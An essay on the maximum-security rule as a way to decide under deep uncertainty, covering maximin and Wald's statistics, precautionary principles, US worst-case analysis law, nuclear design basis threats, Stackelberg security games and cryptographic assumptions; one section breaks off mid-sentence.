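# Assuming the Worst: Maximum Security as a Decision Rule Under Deep Uncertainty

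## What the rule says and where it comes from

The maximum-security rule for dangers that might be very large is to assume the worst credible threat and require the strongest protection available when nobody can reliably estimate either the strength of the threat or the cost of protection. People use it to decide how to contain a dangerous pathogen, how to guard a city against terrorists, or how tightly to secure the files that make up a powerful AI system. Its parts come from statistics, the philosophy of technology and environmental law, but none of those sources recommended quite the whole rule.

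The sentence joins an assumption about the threat to a requirement about protection, and a person can accept either one alone. Suppose a small museum has borrowed a valuable painting. Its director might assume that a professional gang is coming and still buy a mid-priced alarm, because the rest of the budget has to go on fire doors. Another director might expect nobody worse than bored teenagers and still build the best vault on the market, because the lender's contract requires one. People who work in security do separate the two. Securosis' *Always Assume*, a practitioner's post that draws on mountain rescue, advises letting assumptions skew negative and justifying each of them, but not basing every decision on the worst case, because that gets too expensive.

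"Assume" could mean believing that the gang is coming, or planning as though it were until better information turns up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example of the second meaning from toxicology. Regulators take a level of exposure that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get a dose they will accept for humans. A regulator who does this is building in a margin of safety, not concluding that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats, and she should replace the number when real data arrive. The maximum-security rule is also better read as a rule for planning. Someone who adopts the worst case as a belief has to discount evidence on one side only, and Harris and Holm objected in 2002 that this kind of habit distorts people's picture of the world and may do more harm than good in the long run.

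### How little the decision-maker knows

The rule applies only under deep uncertainty, when a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes this condition from three others, including risk, where she can also put a probability on each outcome, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from some activity. Sunstein calls deep uncertainty "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 insisted on the difference between risk that people can measure and uncertainty that they can't. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on legal decisions, treats "Knightian uncertainty", "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms.

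Bounded uncertainty lies between risk and deep uncertainty. The decision-maker knows only that the probability falls within a range, such as between 10% and 20%. If the range is very narrow, such as 1.99% to 2%, she is practically dealing with risk, and if it is very wide, such as 1% to 99%, she is practically in deep uncertainty. Under ignorance, she can't even list the possible outcomes, so she doesn't know what kinds of harm she faces or how large they might be.

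The maximum-security rule is best suited to deep uncertainty. An ignorant decision-maker cannot list the possible outcomes, so she cannot pick out the worst. One who knows a range of probabilities can use the highest as her pessimistic estimate, so she has less need of a rule that ignores probabilities. Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face pure deep uncertainty, so a claim that "nobody can say" how likely an outcome is deserves checking before anyone bases a requirement on it.

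The terminology is not settled, which causes confusion. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* covers the standard rules for choosing without probabilities in a chapter on "ignorance", while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts partial or imprecise probabilities as a form of "uncertainty".

### Maximin, and Wald's inspector

The closest relative of the rule in decision theory is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Write $A$ for the set of options, $S$ for the set of states the world might be in, and $u(a,s)$ for the value of the outcome when someone picks option $a$ and the state turns out to be $s$. Then

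$$g(a)=\min_{s\in S}u(a,s), \qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\,g(a).$$

The number $g(a)$ is the guaranteed minimum of option $a$. Maximin selects the option with the highest $g$. If one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the state and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, because 6 is greater than 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to show how cautious the rule is, since it forgoes a possible 15 to raise the guaranteed minimum by one unit. When outcomes are stated as losses instead of gains, the same rule minimises the largest loss, and statisticians call it minimax.

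Game theorists call $g(a)$ the option's "security level", so in their sense a person who follows maximin maximises security. Engineers use the same term to mean roughly how hard a system is to break into. If a vault might bankrupt the museum, the cheap alarm could have the highest guaranteed minimum even though the vault is harder to break into.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, brought this way of choosing into statistics. He outlined the theory in 1939, connected it with the theory of games in 1945 and set it out in full in a book of 1950. Historians disagree about how much he owed to a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, according to the biography on MacTutor, a history of mathematics site. As Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, frames the problem, a statistician has to choose a procedure $\delta$ for collecting data and acting on them, without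 knowing the true distribution $F$ from which the data come. The quantity $r(F,\delta)$, which he called the risk, is the expected loss from wrong decisions together with the expected cost of collecting the data. A procedure $\delta_0$ is a minimax solution if

$$\sup_{F} r(F,\delta_0)\le \sup_{F} r(F,\delta)\quad\text{for every }\delta,$$

where $\sup_F$ means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) over all the distributions that might be the true one. Wald thought this a reasonable solution when the statistician has no prior probabilities for $F$. He pictured the problem as a game against Nature, and he was careful about the picture. One can hardly claim that Nature wants to hurt the statistician, he wrote, but it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if she did.

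Wald also gave "assume the worst" an exact meaning. Under fairly general conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best procedure for someone who holds the prior probabilities Wald called "least favorable," which make the average loss of the best possible response as high as it can be. Those probabilities may be spread over several states, so assuming the worst in his sense doesn't have to mean being certain that the most frightening one will occur.

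Wald's example of factory inspection shows the difference between minimax and the maximum-security rule. A buyer must accept or reject a whole batch of goods without knowing what share of the units is defective. She could test every unit, but Wald starts from the case where that costs too much. His inspector assumes the worst about the batch and chooses the procedure with the smallest worst-case $r$. Since $r$ includes the cost of testing, that procedure can stop well short of a complete check, whereas an inspector following the maximum-security rule would test every unit.

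Maximin became standard textbook material through R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). One of the two recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the book had been the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades. In *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter first printed in that book, Luce and Raiffa (2012) set up the problem as students still learn it, as a choice among acts whose merits depend on which "state of nature" holds. They kept this apart from games proper, where the uncertainty comes from other players whose wishes are known. Formal work that tests maximin against axioms of rational choice has not settled whether to use it. On Sunstein's reading, this work leaves maximin as one candidate for rational choice but does not show that reason requires it. Anyone who adopts the maximum-security rule has nonetheless committed to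 maximin.

### Jonas and the precautionary principle

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, treated pessimism as a duty, whereas decision theorists treat it as a feature of a formula. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had extended the reach of human action so far that past experience no longer shows where it leads. Forecasters should therefore give the bad prognosis priority over the good, a method he called a "heuristics of fear". The method rested on a prohibition against gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, puts this prohibition at the centre of his case.

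Jonas's instruction covers the assumption but little of the requirement. A forecaster who follows it knows which forecast to heed but still has to work out what to do about it. His prohibition is also narrower than the maximum-security rule, since it concerns the fate of humanity, while people invoke the rule for much smaller harms.

The precautionary principle turned a similar concern into policy. It entered German environmental law in the 1970s, and drafters have since written many versions, which commentators sort into weak and strong. The usual example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, it bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It doesn't require them to do the most they can, and the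 phrase "cost-effective" means that the cost of protection still matters.

For the strong form, people usually cite the statement by some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread Conference. They held that precautionary measures should be taken when an activity threatens harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever wants to carry on the activity bears the burden of proof. This version requires action but does not specify how strong the action should be, and the group also called for examining the full range of alternatives, including no action.

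The rule has a closer legal ancestor than either of these. In 2002 R. B. Stewart sorted precautionary principles into four types, one of which requires the best available technology for any activity with an uncertain potential for significant harm, unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk. Without that exception, and with an added instruction to assume the worst credible threat, this principle would be very nearly the maximum-security rule.

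### Pessimism about the threat, optimism about the bill

The rule has two unknowns, the threat and the cost of protection. People who use it are usually pessimistic only about the threat. They assume the most capable attacker, but use a supplier's advertised price for the protection or leave the cost out.

The museum example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the painting is worth 10 million (all figures here are invented). An alarm costs 1 million and stops amateurs but not professionals. A vault stops everyone, but it costs 2 million if the ground under the building is sound and 12 million if it isn't, and nobody knows which is true.

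| Option | Loss if amateurs come | Loss if professionals come | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Vault, sound ground | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vault, bad ground | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A director who assumes professionals and sound ground compares 11 with 2 and builds the vault. If she is equally gloomy about the ground, she compares 11 with 12, and maximin now favours the alarm. The maximum-security rule, read literally, demands the vault both times. Of course, if the painting were worth 100 million, the vault would win either way (101 against 12). I suspect that this is

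## Choosing the worst case to plan for

In the example, the museum director choosing between an alarm and a vault faced only two kinds of thief. A real director has to draw up the list herself, and she can't decide where to stop by assuming the worst, since she can always think of someone worse. Suppose she adds a gang that has bribed the one guard who knows the vault's combination. On sound ground, the largest loss was previously 2 million with the vault and 11 million with the alarm. The new gang gets the painting either way, so the largest loss is now 12 million with the vault and still 11 million with the alarm. Maximin therefore picks the alarm, even though the vault would still stop every gang without a bribed guard.

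The same thing can happen in any problem of this kind. If $g(a)$ is the guaranteed minimum of option $a$ over a set of states $S$, then adding one more state $s'$ changes it to

$$g'(a)=\min\{g(a),\,u(a,s')\},$$

which can be lower than $g(a)$ but never higher. If $s'$ is a disaster that no option can prevent, and it is bad enough to be the worst state for all of them, every option ends in the same loss plus its own cost and the cheapest one wins. The maximum-security rule goes wrong in the opposite direction, because each new villain calls for stronger protection and the supply of villains is endless. Neither rule gives usable advice until someone has limited $S$.

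Planning for a single scenario doesn't solve the problem, because different options have different worst cases. For the alarm it is a professional gang, and for the vault it is bad ground. The same problem arose in a dispute over an oil port at Galveston, Texas, described in the federal appeals court ruling *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (5th Cir. 1983). Tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons already made over 2,000 trips a year through Galveston Bay, and the developers wanted to bring in supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Larger ships meant fewer trips, and so a lower chance of a spill in some parts of the bay, but the largest were more than six times the size of an average tanker. Someone who planned only for the loss of a supertanker would consider the worst case of building the port but overlook the worst case of not building it.

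### Where to draw the limit

Planners usually limit the scenarios they consider by physical possibility, probability, supporting evidence, or the capability of a particular kind of attacker. The credible worst case is then the most severe scenario that passes their stated test.

Physical possibility is the broadest test for which scenarios to include. It needs no probabilities, and nobody can exclude an unwelcome scenario by calling it far-fetched. For some hazards it also sets a definite worst case. A tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, so the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 defines the worst-case discharge from a vessel as the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather. For facilities, which include offshore wells with no tank of known size, the Act instead uses the largest "foreseeable" discharge. Physical possibility is much less useful for planning against attackers, because almost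 any combination of skill, money and inside help is possible.

A probability floor removes every scenario less likely than a chosen figure. US reviewers of reactor sites use one for accidental plane crashes, and they generally set the danger aside if the yearly chance of a serious radioactive release is below about 1 in 10 million. They can do this because there are good statistics on accidental crashes. Under deep uncertainty, there is no reliable number to compare with the floor. The "one percent doctrine", a counterterrorism maxim that treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, has the same problem, because somebody has to tell 1% from 0.1%. A floor can also remove a tiny chance of an enormous harm, which is what people worry about when they invoke the maximum-security rule. And planners can easily get around a floor by splitting one scenario into several. If the yearly chance of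 losing a tanker is 1 in 1,000, a floor of 1 in 10,000 keeps the scenario. But a planner who lists the loss separately for each of twenty equally dangerous stretches of channel has twenty scenarios at 1 in 20,000 and can drop them all.

Requiring credible evidence avoids the need for a numerical probability. A scenario stays on the list, however unlikely, if data or accepted theory suggest that it could happen. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner similarly requires that threats be realistic before anyone uses maximin. But evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked, and the organisation that wants to go ahead often decides what to study. An attacker with a new method also has good reason to leave no evidence beforehand.

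A planner who expects an attack can instead describe the attacker: the size of the group, its weapons and any help it has inside. Guards can rehearse against this description, and an inspector can test whether they would win. The description also divides up responsibility, because a museum that plans for armed robbers leaves military attacks to the army. But defending against a stronger attacker costs more, so the people who will pay have a reason to argue for planning against a weaker attacker.

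The choice of test therefore depends largely on the hazard. When a fixed quantity of something dangerous limits the possible harm, physical possibility is the simplest test and the hardest to manipulate. For other accidents under deep uncertainty, an evidence test is better than a probability floor because it doesn't require a probability that nobody knows. For attacks, a description of the attackers' capability is the most practical choice, provided that it isn't written by the people paying for the defence.

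### The American duty to analyse the worst case

From 1979 to 1986, a regulation required US federal agencies to analyse the worst case when they went ahead with an action despite missing important information, and it set no limit on what "worst" meant. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires an agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued binding rules on how to write these statements. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, required an agency to obtain any missing information essential to its choice unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get important information, because of the cost or because no known method would produce it, it had to weigh the need for the action against the possible harm. If it then went ahead,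 it had to include a worst-case analysis and say how likely the worst case was.

The American regulation required agencies only to analyse the worst case. An agency could describe a catastrophe in its statement and approve the project anyway, so we can learn from the American experience about choosing a worst case but very little about requiring maximum protection. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) later conceded that the official record doesn't explain why the regulation used worst-case analysis. The aim was apparently to stop agencies from giving unknown harms no weight.

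The case over the Galveston port was an appeals court's first chance to interpret the regulation. Galveston Bay is a nursery for fish, and 98% of Texas's commercial fishing industry relied on species that spend part of their lives there. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the port, modelled an average spill over 24 hours and concluded that any substantial spill might do severe local damage but would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a study of what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo. The trial judge refused to order one, calling it guesswork.

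The Fifth Circuit reversed him on this point. The Corps had argued that the disaster was too remote to need analysis. The judges replied that the regulation already dealt with remoteness by requiring the Corps to state how likely the spill was. The Corps should consider that likelihood when it made its decision, but could not skip the analysis because the spill was unlikely. The judges limited speculation by requiring a worst-case analysis to start from a base of information, such as known tides and currents in the bay. Projections beyond that base don't have to meet the standard of proof that applies to the rest of the environmental impact statement. The Corps could still issue the permits after completing the analysis.

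This case was easy in one respect because everyone agreed that a total loss could happen and the size of the ship capped the spill. Other projects had no such cap, and according to McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, it was unclear how broad an analysis had to be. Later that year the Council proposed guidance that would require the analysis only if the harm passed an initial probability threshold. Yost (1983), who had been the Council's general counsel when it wrote the regulation, attacked the proposal in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. He described the regulation's purpose modestly, as getting professionals to study consequences that were improbable but not inconceivable. Other critics said that a probability threshold would weaken the study of unlikely catastrophes, and the Council withdrew the guidance in 1984.

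It then asked the public whether a threshold should rest on severity, probability or scientific credibility, and 161 responses came in, of which 68 were from business and industry and 33 from public interest groups. A majority reported problems with the worst-case requirement, though they accepted that agencies had to address possible harms when information was missing. In August 1985 the Council on Environmental Quality proposed to abolish the requirement and gave several reasons:

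- The inquiry had no end, because anyone could produce a worse worst case by adding another variable to the scenario.
- There was no accepted method. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, wrote to the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".
- Lawsuits forced agencies to spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.
- Agencies had to discuss harms for which they saw no scientific support. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), a court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to assume that certain herbicides caused cancer in people, although the Bureau maintained that no credible data showed this at any dose.

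The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) adopted the replacement in April 1986. Agencies still had to say what information was missing and why it mattered. They then had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harms using theories or methods that scientists generally accept. The new rule expressly covered unlikely catastrophes, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't "pure conjecture". Credible evidence could include responsible minority views. The Council no longer required agencies to state a probability, but encouraged them to do so when the data were fairly reliable.

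The 1985 proposal had called scientific credibility the threshold that triggers the duty. The Council agreed with a commenter who pointed out that missing information was the trigger, and that credibility was a standard for judging the analysis afterwards. If credibility were the trigger, an agency could say it had no credible evidence of harm and disclose nothing else, which would reward it for not having looked. The final text required the agency to acknowledge the missing information in every case.

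Some of the reasons for the change are stronger than others. The complaint about endlessness is logically correct, and the regulation's text didn't address it, but the courts had begun to. The judges in the Galveston case had asked for a base of information, and a commenter in 1986 said that no court had ever demanded a worst-case analysis without scientific support. The Council didn't dispute this and replied that it was amending the regulation because it considered the requirement itself flawed. The herbicide case is better evidence for the critics, but even there the two sides disagreed about whether the missing data were a reason to stop worrying or to assume harm. An evidence test settles that disagreement in the agency's favour, which could well be a mistake when the agency has done little research.

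The courts took three more years to accept that agencies no longer had this duty. In a case about a ski resort permit in Washington State, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that agencies still had to do a worst-case analysis because the 1978 regulation had only written down what judges already required. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It found that earlier cases had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but not to use this particular method. It deferred to the 1986 regulation because the Council on Environmental Quality had given good reasons for the change, and it held that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis.

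The credible-evidence test lasted until 2025. FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025) still shows it in January of that year, by then at section 1502.21. In February, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of the Council's rules with effect from 11 April, after President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which it had made them. The Council's final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed the withdrawal on 8 January. The Council's stated reason was that it lacks authority to bind other agencies without the 1977 order, so the repeal is not evidence that the test worked badly.

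Agencies now write their own procedures under the Act, which Congress amended in 2023. According to the Council's current guidance, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), the Act still requires agencies to analyse "reasonably foreseeable" effects. They need not do new research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. Unlike the 1986 text, the Act does not spell out that foreseeable effects can include very unlikely catastrophes.

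Worst-case planning survived in a more limited form in the law on oil spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and planners have since had to prepare for worst-case discharges. They also prepare for smaller ones. The Southeast Texas and Southwest Louisiana Area Contingency Plan's *Risk Analysis* (2026) calls for three scenarios: a worst-case spill, the largest reasonably probable spill, and an average one. This keeps planners from neglecting the accidents that responders will mostly face. But a legal duty to plan for the worst case doesn't guarantee that people will be prepared for it. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, Houck argued in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2010) that three existing laws should already have led people to anticipate and prepare for the disaster.

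### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators limit the worst case that plants must plan for by describing an attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its description the "design basis threat", and a plant's owner must be able to defeat anyone who fits it. The public version, in 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die. They can work in several teams, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. The description also covers an insider acting alone, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the size of the bombs secret. It stages a mock attack on each plant at least every three years to test the guards.

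The description has an upper limit. Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, owners don't have to design their plants to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States". The government adopted this rule in 1967, after an objector argued that a reactor planned for Turkey Point in Florida would be within easy reach of Cuba. Attacks by foreign states were excluded because defending against them is the job of the armed forces, not because anyone thought them physically impossible.

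Below that boundary, the NRC has tended to strengthen the description after an attack has shown what attackers can do. It added truck bombs in 1994, the year after terrorists used one against the World Trade Center. In April 2003, after the September 2001 attacks, it issued an order that added more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the description through a formal rulemaking and to consider a list of dangers that included attack from the air. The NRC finished the rulemaking in 2007.

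The NRC's design basis threat left out deliberate attack by a large aircraft, which seemed odd because that was the method used in 2001. In 2004 an advocacy group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned the NRC to match the threat to the September 2001 attacks and to make owners build shields of steel beams and cables around their reactors. The NRC answered that a private guard force can't reasonably be expected to shoot down an airliner, that the military and the aviation authorities are responsible for stopping one, and that it had already ordered owners to prepare for large fires and explosions. It added that its studies had found a crash unlikely to cause a release that would endanger the public. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2009. That year the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and to include features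 that would keep the fuel cooled or contained, but it still classed such a crash as beyond the design basis.

Both sides had a reasonable point, because they were using the design basis threat for different purposes. The critics treated it as an estimate of what terrorists might do, so an airliner plainly belonged in it. The NRC treated it as a statement of what a company's guards must be able to defeat, so it made sense to leave airliners to the air force. People who forget this difference can wrongly assume that a plant that meets the design basis threat is safe against everything that might plausibly happen to it.

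Dividing duties this way also makes cost a consideration in defining the threat. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in a March 2006 report. It found the NRC's process generally logical. The number of attackers in the 2003 description broadly matched what the NRC's threat specialists had first recommended, but other elements did not. The specialists had changed some recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which objected to certain weapons. NRC officials said further analysis of intelligence explained the changes. The GAO did not conclude that cost had decided the outcome, but it said the process created the appearance that the changes reflected what the industry thought feasible to defend against instead of what terrorists could do. The same staff had assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments,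 so the GAO recommended separating the two jobs. It also wanted the commissioners to have explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle.

### Signs of a badly drawn limit

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a scenario appeared on the list only after someone had settled on a measure, it may be there to justify the measure. Suppose the museum director has already promised the contract to a vault builder and then discovers that professional gangs are active in the area. She may be right about the gangs, but she would be more convincing if she had written her list before talking to the builder. Removals need the same check, as when a weapon leaves the list soon after the people who would have to defend against it learn what the defense would cost. In either case, a reviewer should ask what new information about the threat arrived in between, and should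 be suspicious if there was none.

Another sign is a limit that matches what the planner's tools can handle. The Corps could model the spread of oil for only 24 hours, and it based its conclusions about any substantial spill on that period, even though oil does not become harmless after a day.

Elaborate scenarios also need a second look, because each extra detail tends to make a story more vivid but cannot make it more probable. A reviewer can remove the details one at a time and see whether the recommended measure changes. If the director's case for a better vault fails once the thieves no longer have a stolen police van, the case depends on the van, and someone should provide evidence that thieves might use one.

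Finally, someone should be responsible for whatever the limit leaves out. When the NRC excluded airliners, it could name the agencies that were supposed to stop them. A planner who can't name anyone may still have a good reason to exclude a scenario, such as that it is not credible or that nothing can be done about it, but she should write the reason down. Otherwise the people living near the plant will probably assume that someone is guarding against it.

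## Whether the threat adapts to the defence

Suppose that a museum has 1,000 windows and that one has a weak frame. If a storm throws a branch at a random window, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it hits the weak one. A burglar can test the frames first. If he tests $k$ windows at random and a fraction $f$ of them are weak, he finds a weak one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

With $f=1/1000$, this comes to about 63% after 1,000 tests and 95% after 3,000. A burglar who methodically checks the whole building is certain to find the weakness. The difference between the two cases is that the burglar is looking for the weakness, which is equally rare in both.

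Pessimism is more reasonable against an adaptive adversary, who observes the defence and chooses the attack accordingly, than against a natural hazard. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contrasts a bridge engineer, who has to find a design that stands up, with a cryptographer, who has to find one that survives every attack her opponents can think of. Designers are also bad at imagining those attacks. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student in the early 1970s and believed that no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a codebreaking homework exercise.

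### Estimates that an opponent can read

An adversary can also read a probability estimate and make it wrong by acting on it, whereas an earthquake forecast doesn't change where earthquakes strike. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. A less confident attacker might instead attempt whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct even if they had drawn it up at random.

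Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 by defending one target heavily, or to 200,000 by defending both lightly. The attacker should choose B, so the defender should defend only B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will use B if it will (a 60% chance) and otherwise try A. Defending only B then saves $0.6\times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$ lives on average, while defending both saves $(0.6+0.4\times 0.3)\times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$. If he could learn very little in advance, defending only B would again be better.

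The defender often doesn't know what the attacker can learn, so Brown and Cox recommend that she consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with what she does know, then choose the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. This approach is less pessimistic than the maximum-security rule because it works within a fixed budget.

Brown and Cox were arguing against Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who accept in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* that terrorists may adapt, and who suggest game theory as an additional tool. The two sides mostly disagree about whether experts can put a useful number on an attacker's decision. Brown and Cox's examples are invented, so they show that such numbers can mislead but not how often.

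### The zero-sum case for maximin

Wald's statistician only pretended that Nature was her enemy, but a defender in a zero-sum game has a real one, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The opponent's best reply to any option is the one that leaves the defender worst off, so against a competent opponent she should expect each option to give its guaranteed minimum. Maximin therefore picks the option with the best expected result.

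Take two sites worth 3 and 1, and a defender who can guard only one of them each night. A guarded site loses nothing and an unguarded one loses its full value. If she guards the first site with probability $p$, her expected loss is $3(1-p)$ when the opponent attacks the first site and $p$ when he attacks the second. He will choose whichever is larger. She does best by making them equal:

$$3(1-p)=p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac34,\qquad \text{expected loss}=0.75 .$$

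If the defender always guarded the first site, the attacker would strike the second and she would lose 1. But if a hazard strikes each site equally often, and she guards the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, her expected loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 3(1-p)+\tfrac12 p = 1.5-p$, so she should always guard the first.

| How often she guards the first site | Expected loss against an attacker who knows $p$ | Expected loss against a hazard that strikes each site equally often |
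|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 1 |
| Never | 3 | 1.5 |

So the precaution that lowers her average loss by 0.25 against the attacker raises it by 0.25 against the hazard. She can see this without knowing the hazard's exact probability. If it strikes the first site with probability $q$, always guarding that site loses $1-q$ on average, which is less than the mixed strategy loses whenever $q$ is above 1/4.

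*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds the same pattern in a more general model. Against chance, a defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good. Against a strategic opponent, she should spread them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion. The 3/4 mix in the two-site game is proportional to the sites' values only because there are two sites. With a third site worth 1, she should guard the first site 5/7 of the time and each of the others 1/7, for an expected loss of 6/7. Guarding in proportion to value would cover the first site only 3/5 of the time, and an attack there would cause an expected loss of 1.2.

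The 3/4 mix can still lose 3 on a single night, whereas always guarding the first site never loses more than 1. Maximin therefore favours mixing only if she measures options by their expected loss, as Wald did. The mix also works only if the attacker can't see where the guard is that night. If he can, he always attacks the unguarded site, and the mix loses 1.5 on average, compared with at most 1 for always guarding the first site.

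### Security games, and opponents with other aims

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game. The defender moves first by committing to a random pattern of protection, and the attacker studies the pattern before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two systems built on this model. ARMOR helped police at Los Angeles International Airport place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and IRIS helped the US Federal Air Marshals Service assign marshals to flights.

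Neither of these uses a zero-sum game, because an attacker's aims are seldom the exact reverse of the defender's. He may care about the cost of mounting the attack or its value as propaganda, which may matter little to her. An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows the difference this can make. A defender has one guard for three targets, which the attacker likes equally. She gains 1, 2 or 3 if she catches him at the first, second or third target, and nothing if he gets away. Under maximin, she guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees her an expected gain of 6/11 wherever he goes. But she can do better by using what she knows about his preferences. If she guards the first two slightly more than a third of the time and the third slightly less, he prefers the third, and her expected gain is almost 1.

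This is risky, though. If he slightly prefers the first target, he goes there and she gains only about 1/3. Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Risk, Security and Robust Solutions*, criticise Stackelberg models for this reason. In their example, a patrol divides its time between two houses, and a tiny change in the division can send the burglar from one house to the other. They would have the defender list the ways an attacker might behave and prepare for the worst. So maximin is a sensible fallback when she doesn't know the attacker's aims, but it wastes information when she does.

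The zero-sum argument also weakens if the opponent is poorly informed. A burglar who doesn't know which site is worth more may choose at random, which makes him no worse than the hazard. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker*, model a defender who may face either a strategic or a non-strategic terrorist. In the two-site game, if the attacker is strategic with probability $s$ and otherwise picks a site at random, a defender who always guards the first site loses $0.5+0.5s$ on average. This is less than the 0.75 she loses by mixing if $s$ is below one half, so she should mix only if she thinks he is more likely than not to be strategic.

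Attackers may also be unable to watch the defence, for example when the guards are undercover. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this often doesn't matter when the attacker can hit only one target. If every guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, the best pattern against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium pattern against one who can't. The airport meets this condition, but the air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. In simulated games without the condition, the result still held nearly always. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

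### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Cryptographers routinely assume that the enemy knows exactly how their cipher works and lacks only the key, the secret number that sets up the cipher for a particular user. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) traces this practice to a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

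This assumption is pessimistic, but it sets a clear limit on the worst case. A cipher's designer doesn't have to plan for an enemy who already has the key, so she avoids the endless list of possible attackers that made worst-case planning so difficult for the museum director. Similarly, an attacker facing the random patrol may know that the guard spends three quarters of her nights at the first site, but he must not know where she is tonight.

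Assuming the worst places little burden on a cipher's users. Once someone has designed a good cipher, everyone can use it with little extra effort or expense. Adding one binary digit to the key doubles the number of keys an enemy has to try, while the user hardly notices the difference. If a key leaks, she can replace it in minutes, whereas replacing a secret design could take years. Publishing the design also lets other experts look for mistakes like Zimmermann's. If the assumption turns out to be too gloomy, she has lost almost nothing, whereas a museum that hires guards against an army has spent the money even if the army never comes.

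Even in cryptography, adding more protection doesn't always make a system stronger. According to Arbital, the designers of Germany's Enigma cipher machine added an extra wheel in 1926 that sent each letter back through the other wheels. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which helped codebreakers enormously. Someone who wants the strongest available protection should therefore judge it by the attacks it stops rather than by how much has been added.

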